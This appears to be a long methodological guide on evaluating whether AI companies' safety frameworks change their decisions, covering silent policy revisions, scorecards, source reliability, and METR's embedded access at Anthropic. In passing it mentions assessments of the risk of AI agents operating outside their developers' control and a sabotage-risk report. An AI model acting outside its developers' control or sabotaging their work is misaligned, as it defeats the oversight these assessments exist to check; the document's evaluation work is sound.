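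OpenAI's April 2025 revision contained both announced and unannounced changes. The company wrote in its changelog that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported this the next day, and safety experts were divided over the revision as a whole. But OpenAI added a footnote saying that modified versions of a model below the High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. None of the changelog's twelve items mentions the footnote.

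### A worked example from Meta

Meta's commitment about models that reach its "high" risk threshold is an example of a complete entry. The wording and codes come from Zhu's data.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version 1.1, February 3, 2025 | If a model would significantly help someone bring about a catastrophic outcome, Meta will not release it externally. It will apply safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate. |
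| Version 1.1, as replaced by March 28, 2025 | The trigger is now significant help with a "threat scenario". |
| Version 2, April 7, 2026 | Meta will not deploy the model externally unless it has strong evidence that its safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
| What changed between 1.1 and 2 | The consequence of a high result, and the evidence Meta needs before it can deploy |
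| Text code | Weakened, flagged as mixed |
| Announcement | Announced. The changelog gives the change as "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". |

Coding this change as a weakening is reasonable, because a flat refusal to release became a conditional one, but it is open to argument. The 2025 text already had Meta working to bring the risk down to moderate, and it could be read as allowing a release once that work had succeeded. On that reading, Meta mostly wrote down what it had meant all along, and the new demand for evidence makes the commitment stricter. An evaluator should record both versions of the text alongside the code so that others can dispute the coding.

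Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index, a set of company grades from the Future of Life Institute, named Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as four companies that had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Meta's commitment in the table is about release, so an evaluator would need to find out which of Meta's sentences the reviewers had in mind before treating the two judgments as agreeing.

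### Coding what the company did

Zhu's codes describe documents, so an evaluator needs a second set to describe what companies do. A company can weaken a promise and still do more than the new version requires, or it can leave a promise unchanged and ignore it.

The most useful public source for this is the Watchtower page, where the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, logs changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Five codes should cover most of what an evaluator finds there and elsewhere. None of these organizations uses this scheme, so the examples are illustrations and not their findings.

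| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what it promised, on time. | Amazon published its framework on February 9, 2025, a day before the deadline set at the Seoul summit. |
| Late | The company did it after the deadline. | xAI published a draft on the day of the deadline and a complete framework in August. |
| Disputed | The company and its critics disagree about what the commitment required or whether it applied. | OpenAI, Google and xAI each defended a release that The Midas Project considers a failure to follow the company's framework. |
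| Broken | The company did not do it, and no reasonable reading of the text excuses that. | Mistral AI promised a framework at Seoul but was missing from METR's list of published ones in December 2025. |
| Unverifiable | The evidence that would settle the matter is not public. | A company promises to limit which employees can reach its model weights. |

A commitment with several parts needs a code for each part. The Midas Project (2025) found in February 2025 that ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of their pledge. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published a document by the deadline. Some documents are also hard to classify. METR counts neither IBM's summary of its existing governance practices nor Samsung's framework for on-device AI as a framework for severe risks. It's best to set the coding rules before checking which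 companies they favor.

Companies at Seoul also promised to publish updates explaining any changes to their approach and the reasons for them, according to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. xAI signed, but Zhu found no explanation for its four revisions. An evaluator could reasonably code xAI's promise as broken.

When a company complies with the current version of its policy, the evaluator should also note whether the same conduct would have broken an earlier version. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had by then set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but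 not the detailed warning-sign tests it had also promised. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also said it had not determined that the model needed ASL-3 protections and was applying them as a precaution.

This case needs separate entries for the policy's wording and Anthropic's actions. Anthropic weakened the commitment when it changed the system of levels. By May 2025 the original promise no longer applied, so the company did not break the policy then in force on this point. Whether it broke the 2023 promise is disputed. Anthropic revised the policy again about a week before the release, and an evaluator might want to trace that revision as a separate decision.

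Lovely clarified after publication that Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight the change to the ASL-4 commitment, but that a redline linked from the page discussed it. An evaluator should therefore check everything a company published about a revision before coding a change as silent.

The Midas Project found that Anthropic had removed its White House commitments from its transparency page, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The removal belongs in the record as a change in what Anthropic disclosed, because it doesn't show that the company stopped testing its models or sharing information.

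Revisions can also make later conduct harder to check. Google DeepMind's second framework illustrated one threshold for AI-accelerated research with progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. The third removed the number and dates and referred only to "historical rates". xAI had promised to deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, but by June 2026 it had replaced this with a general standard of acceptable risk. Anyone with the test results could have checked the old promise, but xAI decides what counts as acceptable under the new one, so an evaluator may have to label it "unverifiable" instead of "kept" or "broken".

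### How much change companies leave unannounced

Seven of the twelve companies had published at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu traced twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which yielded 710 commitment instances. Four of the pairs were from xAI, which had published nothing about its revisions, so Zhu calculated a silent revision rate only for the other eight. This rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the company's own account of its revisions.

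The rate has a strict and a lenient form. If *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number that were silent and *P* the number that were partially announced, then:

- strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Across the eight pairs there were 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent, meaning the company gave no hint of them, and 134 were partially announced, meaning the company indicated the general area but left readers to find the change themselves. The strict rate counts both groups and is 64% (252/392), while the lenient rate counts only silent changes and is 30% (118/392).

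| Revision | Company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemized | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemized | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
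| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemized | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemized | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Itemized | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words and explains at length why the company loosened its unilateral commitments, but 58 of the 86 material changes were still silent under the strict reading. The share of silent changes was 61% with itemized changelogs and 70% with narrative accounts, but with only eight revisions, that gap could easily be chance.

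Redlines make every edit visible. Anthropic published them for five of the eight revisions to its safety framework, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu checked one small revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted two of them on a strict reading. A redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment.

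SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification when it makes a material change, but not a list of what changed. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few cases, and proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction.

Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, including xAI's, and 230 of them (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Companies also added 173 commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision.

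Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The lenient rates were almost the same, at 33% and 30%, because companies pointed to weakened commitments about as often as to strengthened ones. The strict rates differ because companies more often failed to say which way the weakened ones had moved.

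The statistical evidence for this difference is moderate. Zhu reports a probability of about 2% that chance would produce it, but the test treats every change as independent, and changes within one revision are not, since the same people write the whole changelog. A cruder check is to count revisions. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time if each revision were equally likely to go either way.

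The most serious limitation is that no human coded the data independently of Zhu. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first pass. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. The reliability checks used more Claude models. On a sample of fifty rows, they agreed closely with Zhu about whether a change was material and about its direction. They agreed much less about whether it was announced. Agreement on that question was about 0.6 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

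When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, many moved from silent to partially announced. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote, with the caveat that it counts vague disclosure as silence. Anthropic's revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes, and all the models used as coders were Anthropic's. Nothing suggests that this biased the results, but a check by outside human coders would be worthwhile.

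The rates also depend on how finely the coder splits the text. When Zhu counted framework sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate dropped to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. No one has measured silent revision in other industries, so it's unclear whether 64% is unusually high. Zhu makes no claim about motive. A staff member proud of a new safeguard may write about it and forget to mention the clause it replaced.

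### What other published scores measure

Several groups have scored AI companies on their commitments. An evaluator can use the data behind these scores but needs to know whether each score measures the wording of a commitment, what the company disclosed or what it did.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the text of twelve frameworks. They rated each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so a demanding standard only partly explains the low scores.

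Stelling and colleagues scored what each framework said, not whether the company followed it. A company that wrote detailed promises and ignored them would score well, and a careful company that published little would score badly. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's is for version 2.2, which the company has since replaced. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The scores on individual criteria are more useful than the totals for choosing cases. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model, which suggests that an evaluator could often work out whose decision to trace. None reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify.

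*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to measuring conduct, but it measures only what companies disclosed. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight 2023 White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for sixteen companies, using only evidence that each company had itself published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple was lowest with 13%.

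A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, though the company may still have acted. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and there are good reasons to keep security evidence private. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that make no such products received full credit. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

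Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or 76%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two people answering at random, each saying yes 53% of the time, would agree on about half. The paper also gives the average for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the first calculation and 100% in the second. Anyone who reuses the scores should check the evidence for each answer.

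The Midas Project's Seoul tracker grades companies on both conduct (whether they published a framework by the deadline) and text (how good the framework was). Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six of the sixteen companies received an F. Watchtower mainly records conduct and revisions, and it is a good place to find disputed cases. It can't show how often companies keep their promises, because it logs changes and apparent violations but not the many occasions when a company did what it had said it would.

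None of these sources measures contribution, because none compares a company's decision with what it would have decided without the commitment. The White House study's scores can't replace that comparison. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the early signatories probably scored higher because their business practices already fit the commitments better, rather than because promising first made them try harder. If so, the commitments need not have changed anything.

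The same researchers recommend that companies report publicly on what they did about each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did. Such reports would be very helpful, but companies would be reporting on themselves, so an evaluator would still want to check the reports against internal emails.

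## Getting evidence from inside companies and judging how far to trust it

To find out why a company made a decision, an evaluator needs to know what its managers were thinking beforehand. The best evidence is usually in messages and meeting notes that only employees can read. Outsiders mostly get accounts written for a purpose, so it matters who wrote them, for whom, and what the author stood to gain.

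The table ranks eight kinds of source, from the most to the least trustworthy on the question of why a company acted.

| Source | Who makes it, and for whom | What the author gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal messages and meeting records from before the decision | Staff, for colleagues | Approval for a plan, or a win in an argument | Staff who expect lawyers or evaluators to read their messages write more carefully. |
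| Court exhibits and sworn testimony | Staff and witnesses, for a court | An advantage for the side that files them | Each side picks the passages that help it. |
| Reports by embedded evaluators | Outsiders with inside access, for the public | A name for rigor, and continued access | The company may control what they can publish. |
| Whistleblowers' accounts | Current or former employees, for regulators or journalists | A chance to stop something harmful, or to settle a score | One person seldom saw the whole decision. |
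| Securities filings | Executives and lawyers, for investors | Money, and protection from lawsuits | Lawyers list risks without saying how likely they are. |
| Risk reports | The company's risk staff, for the public and regulators | Trust, and evidence of compliance | The company assesses itself. |
| Interviews after the event | Managers, for the evaluator | A flattering account of their own part | People remember their reasons as tidier than they were. |
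| Press statements | Communications staff, for customers and journalists | Good publicity | The statement would often be the same whatever the real reason. |

This order is a judgment, not an established standard, and it would be different for other questions. For example, a press statement is good evidence of a model's launch date, and a manager's diary may be worse.

Parts of the same source can also deserve different levels of trust. A lawsuit's opening complaint is one side's argument and belongs near the bottom of the table, but an email attached to it may deserve more trust if its author didn't expect a judge to read it. Interviews are more useful when the evaluator talks separately to people who disagreed at the time, including whoever wanted to launch sooner, and asks each of them for documents.

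### Testimony from people with something to gain

Almost everyone who knows why a company acted works there or used to, so an evaluator can't discard every statement from someone with a stake in the answer. It is better to ask how likely the person would be to make the statement if the framework had played no part in the decision.

Suppose a company delays a launch by two months and its spokesperson credits the safety framework. If the framework really caused the delay, the spokesperson would probably say so, perhaps 90% of the time. But if a shortage of chips caused it, the spokesperson might still credit the framework 60% of the time, because caution sounds better than poor planning. The statement is then only one and a half times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. Now suppose that an engineer complained to a colleague, a week before the decision, that the model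 would ship on Tuesday if the policy didn't require another filter. Few engineers would happen to write that even if it were true, say 20%, but hardly any would write it if it were false, say 1%. That message is twenty times as likely if the framework mattered. (All four percentages are invented, and process tracing has a formal rule for using such ratios.)

The rule also explains why a company's admissions deserve more weight than its boasts. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had failed to run on some traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. This traffic was 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company has little reason to invent a failure like that, so an evaluator can be fairly confident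 it happened.

It is less clear whether the framework had anything to do with finding or disclosing the gap. In his post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic revealed a good deal that it did not have to, provided it isn't silently leaving out the worst. If so, legal duty is a less likely explanation for the disclosure. An evaluator would also want to know how staff found the gap. If they found it while collecting material for the report, Anthropic's commitment to publish such reports helped expose a broken safeguard.

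Statements that go against a company's interest can be hard to identify. A warning that AI is dramatically speeding up a company's research might encourage investors to buy its shares, and it also protects the company if a shareholder later sues. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the fall of 2026, at a valuation expected to exceed $2 trillion, so its statements about risk had an audience with a lot of money at stake.

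### What Anthropic let METR see

METR's work at Anthropic is the fullest public example of an outside group examining a frontier company from within. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI operating outside their developers' control. For a separate review that March, Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence, including a fuller version of its report on sabotage risk (METR, 2026).

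METR then examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research, in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from a model automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too crudely worded to be much use for judging overall risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Without other evidence about the model, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as it first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and it recommends the first. An evaluator should keep both, for the same reason as they should keep replaced versions of a framework.

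METR's study of Anthropic, the deepest so far, ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

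METR could see the date on which each model became available to most employees. These dates are very useful for tracing decisions, because a company may use a model for months before launching it, or may never launch it, and a timeline built from public releases would show neither.

On October 15, while this study was under way, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk assessment team has. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the publication terms. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information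 in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, but it may not reveal what was removed.

These terms are narrower than the ones that governed METR's two November publications.

| Engagement | Anthropic's control over the text | What METR reported about redactions |
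|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March 2026 | It could have non-public information removed, as could the other companies. | Except where the report noted otherwise, nothing further that the companies removed was important to the conclusions. |
| Study of research speed and review of the August risk report, both published November 5, 2026 | It could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that it had done so and whether findings depended on what was missing. | In the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. |
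| Embedded team, announced October 15, 2026 | It has no veto, and can require redactions only in set categories. | METR may publicly judge whether redactions are justified. |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the pilot's terms, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the terms for the November study. The November study began two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, which may be why its terms were broader. An evaluator should therefore check which agreement covers a report before relying on the promise of narrow redactions.

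Anthropic told METR that the November redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It also published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. As a result, readers have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words, quoted by Brinsa.

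Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 seeking the redacted material. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 and refused to supply the full report or the missing information. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) answered the same day that Anthropic's reasons for not publishing the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

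### Whether METR is independent enough

When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and can lose any authority it has if Anthropic decides to take it away.

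Gyges's evidence on the first point is METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client's firm would normally have to stay off the audit, and by that standard METR might have to withdraw.

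Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators should have expertise and be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. METR seems to do well on financial independence. Anthropic doesn't pay it for this work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic did provide free use of its models for the November study, which METR used mostly to analyze data. But none of this resolves the concern about friendships, and an evaluator whose work depends on access has a reason not to offend the company that grants it.

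METR may also be biased because it helped to invent scaling policies. If it reported that a framework had changed a decision, it would also be reporting that one of its own ideas worked. This matters more for testing frameworks than for testing models. Such a finding would still be evidence, but it would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the result confirmed it.

METR's criticism of Anthropic is some evidence of independence. Deliberate favoritism seems unlikely, because METR pointed out that Anthropic had miscounted a survey response and wrote that Anthropic's report did not support its conclusion. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall judgment of catastrophic risk both times it reviewed the sections on automated research. They may have agreed because the judgments were right, or because people who share friends and an office building also share some assumptions and miss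 the same problems.

The objection about staffing has some merit. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks amounts to a little over half a year of one person's work, to cover an entire company's research. Six embedded staff can do more, but they also have to assess models, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would also help with independence, because a second group could run them without having to trust the first.

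Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of bank supervisors, who act for a government and can compel a bank to answer. METR can only ask, and Anthropic agreed to the arrangement voluntarily. That is a serious weakness if METR is supposed to stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, but it matters less to an evaluator who wants to use METR's account as evidence of what happened.

### How Anthropic came to declare a threshold

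METR's access revealed most about how a company declares that it has met a threshold, which outsiders rarely see. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Between August and November 2026, the company switched from reporting that it had not met this threshold to reporting that it had, apparently without changing the threshold's wording.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes that wording from the version that took effect in July. Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

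- it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research;
- the increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The statements that followed were all about this threshold, or seemed to be, but they measured different things.

| Date | Source | What it said |
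|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's public risk report, on models up to July 15 | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". |
| August | The private version that METR read | The central estimate is just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing for its share sale | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
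| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | The July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold already. |
| November 5 | METR's study of research speed | In October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. |
| November 10 | Anthropic's amended filing | The company has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. |

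An evaluator with only the public August report would have recorded a result clearly below the threshold. The private version shows that the result was close to it. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

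The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so someone had to make a judgment. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that Anthropic's own tests of research tasks were no longer much help either, because the models had reached the top of the scale.

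The public sentence matched the company's central estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But it left out the company's own doubt, which readers needed in order to know that the threshold was close. One would expect this kind of distortion if Anthropic had reason to avoid declaring the threshold reached, but it also happens when someone shortens a long technical report. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator could compare earlier drafts of the sentence and find out what the policy would have required of Anthropic if it had declared the threshold reached in August. If the policy would have required very little, Anthropic had little reason to avoid the declaration.

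The statements are also less contradictory than they look. The August report compared the speed of research with what it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the speed of progress with an earlier period, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If that guess is right, progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times the old rate instead of 2, so AI was making it about 1.7 times as fast. On those figures, Anthropic could have correctly repeated its August sentence in October, even while METR was reporting a doubling.

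The policy uses a third comparison, with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 10% higher than the average in METR's baseline period, METR's doubling is only 1.8 times the policy's baseline. If AI was already helping noticeably by 2025, the correction would raise the multiple instead. METR's study also covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities overall. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see its unredacted version, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading, but the published numbers are not enough to show whether it is right.

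In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. Its expectations therefore matter more than its exact estimate. By August it already had an estimate just below two and evidence that capability growth was accelerating, according to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the risk report. The post quotes the report's definition of the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", which doesn't mention expectations. It is fair to ask why the company didn't expect a doubling in August.

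Anthropic may have learned something in between. METR found that results from newer, unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a one-time jump. Anthropic may also have responded to METR's findings, which it would have seen before publication so that it could redact them. Its lawyers may have wanted investors to know about a threshold that the company was likely to reach anyway. Basing the declaration on expectations also let Anthropic avoid conceding that the August report was wrong. METR's report came out between the two filings, or very close to the first, but that order proves little because METR had been working inside the company since August.

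If the policy's wording mattered, it was probably because of the word "expect". A policy that required Anthropic to observe a doubling would have let the company keep saying "not yet". An evaluator could test this by looking for messages from early November that discuss what "expect" means, and for any sign that the securities lawyers would have insisted on the same disclosure without it. Whether the declaration then contributed to the training delay Anthropic announced on November 30 is a separate question.

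### Treating redacted evidence as missing

Readers have little basis for assuming that Anthropic redacted evidence because it was damaging, or that the evidence was reassuring because METR saw it and still judged the risk low. Anthropic's stated test for removing something was whether it would help competitors, and a secret training method could help them whether or not it made the company look reckless. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled how to read it.

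METR was fairly well placed to judge, so its conclusion still counts as evidence, but only once. An evaluator who gives weight to the conclusion and then adds more for the hidden evidence that supposedly supports it is counting the same information twice.

An evaluator can handle a redaction by imagining the two extremes of what it might hide. Suppose that Anthropic had redacted an August email thread about whether to declare the threshold crossed. The thread could show executives overruling a risk team that said the company had crossed it, or it could show everyone agreeing that the evidence fell short. The evaluator can report a finding about the declaration if it would hold in both cases. If it would hold in only one, the evaluator should report that outsiders can't tell. The evaluator should also record who removed the material, the reason they gave, and whether METR thought the redaction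 was justified.

If an evaluator reads every set of minutes from the month before a launch and finds no mention of the framework, that is some evidence that the framework didn't delay the launch, because a delay it caused would probably have come up. An evaluator who asked for the minutes and didn't get them has learned almost nothing about the launch.

An evaluator can learn more from a refusal when the company's stated reason no longer covers it. Competitors could learn from a published report, but much less from a copy that a parliamentary committee kept confidential. If Anthropic also turned down Byrne's second request, commercial secrecy would be a weaker explanation, though fear of a leak might still be enough to explain the refusal. Even then, the evaluator would have a reason to trust the company's summaries a little less, but would still not know what the missing pages contain.

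## Comparing companies with context-mechanism-outcome analysis

An evaluator without access to a company's internal decisions can still learn something by comparing several companies. Between August 2025 and February 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Google each released a model in a way that the Midas Project considers a failure to follow the company's own framework. xAI said its limit did not apply to a model built for coding, OpenAI said the relevant wording was ambiguous, and Google said its update ran on a model it had already tested. All three answers are about what the commitment covered, which suggests a common cause, perhaps how companies write their commitments or who can check them. Evaluators can use context-mechanism-outcome analysis, also called realist evaluation, to turn this hunch into a claim that evidence could contradict.

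### What counts as a mechanism

In their 1997 book on the method, Pawson and Tilley started from the idea that a policy changes nothing until people respond to it. TASO's *Realist evaluation* quotes their summary that "causal outcomes follow from mechanisms acting in contexts". According to the UK government's *Supplementary Guide* to the method, a mechanism combines what a policy offers people with how they respond. A safety framework might offer a tester a reason to object to a launch. Whether the tester uses it depends on the context, such as what happened to the last person who objected.

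The guide gives an example from crime prevention. Evaluators had thought of four ways in which marking property might reduce burglary: marked goods might be harder to sell, help to convict thieves, or get back to their owners more often, or burglars might stay away because they expected trouble. A researcher tested these ideas in three fairly isolated villages, where a police officer visited every house and there was a lot of local publicity. Burglaries fell, and the evidence pointed to deterrence. But the researcher suggested that the window stickers showing that a household was taking part might have put burglars off more than the marks did. If so, a town that marked property but left out the stickers could get no benefit. Similarly, a company that copies another's safety framework could leave out the part that made it work.

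Realist evaluation needs no separate control group, because the evaluator compares people or organizations that are subject to the same policy in different circumstances. The UK government found it useful for an electricity market scheme with few participants, where evaluators could not control who took part. Safety frameworks also involve few companies, and evaluators cannot control which ones adopt them.

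### Drafting and repairing a configuration

The evaluator's working unit is a configuration, a sentence that links one context, one mechanism and one outcome. The work has four steps:

1. Draft several configurations from earlier research and from what the policy's designers expected.
2. Find cases that differ in the contexts that the configurations mention.
3. Check whether the outcomes differ as predicted, then look for evidence that people reasoned in the way the configuration describes.
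4. Rewrite or drop the configurations that failed, and test the survivors on new cases.

BetterEvaluation's *Realist evaluation* describes an evaluation of a £15.7 million British aid program that helped civil servants in twelve countries use research evidence. The evaluators began with 19 context-mechanism-outcome configurations. Over three years they interviewed 567 people in six of the countries, merged some configurations, dropped others, and reported on five. An evaluator of AI companies has far fewer people to interview, so they should probably start with fewer configurations.

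It is easy to write a context-mechanism-outcome configuration that sounds reasonable but is almost impossible to test. One example is "in companies with a strong safety culture, the safety framework leads to more responsible releases." The "mechanism" here is only the policy itself, and an evaluator could easily infer the culture from the releases that the culture is supposed to explain. The table shows one way to repair this configuration.

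| Part | First draft | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The company has a strong safety culture. | The head of safety can postpone a launch without the chief executive's consent. |
| Feature of the policy | None | The framework states the threshold as a test score. |
| Mechanism | The safety framework | Testers report a crossing because they can point to the score and don't have to argue that the model is dangerous. |
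| Outcome | Releases are more responsible. | The company declares the crossing before it fixes the launch date. |

An evaluator could show that the revised version is wrong by finding a company with an independent head of safety and a numerical threshold where testers still kept quiet, or where they spoke up for some other reason.

Professional evaluators make the first draft's mistake too. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo (2022), in *Methods in realist evaluation*, found 283 published realist evaluations, 102 of which linked a single mechanism to a context and an outcome. They note that an earlier review found that many of the supposed mechanisms in such studies were program activities. Even the British guide is a little confusing here. In its opening illustration, a spark makes dry gunpowder explode, and the guide calls the spark the mechanism. By its own definition, the spark is closer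 to the policy, and the mechanism should include how the powder reacts.

Critics of the method are partly right that context and mechanism are hard to tell apart. It helps to list the policy's features separately, as the evaluators of the aid program did, and to record when each thing happened. The context is whatever was in place before people responded to the policy, and the mechanism is the reasoning that followed. Some things can still be either. Testers' confidence that nobody will punish them is context if it came from years of good management, but part of the mechanism if the framework's protections created it. If a framework leads a company to hire fifty safety staff this year, they become part of the context for next year's decisions.

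### What hospitals and chemical plants suggest

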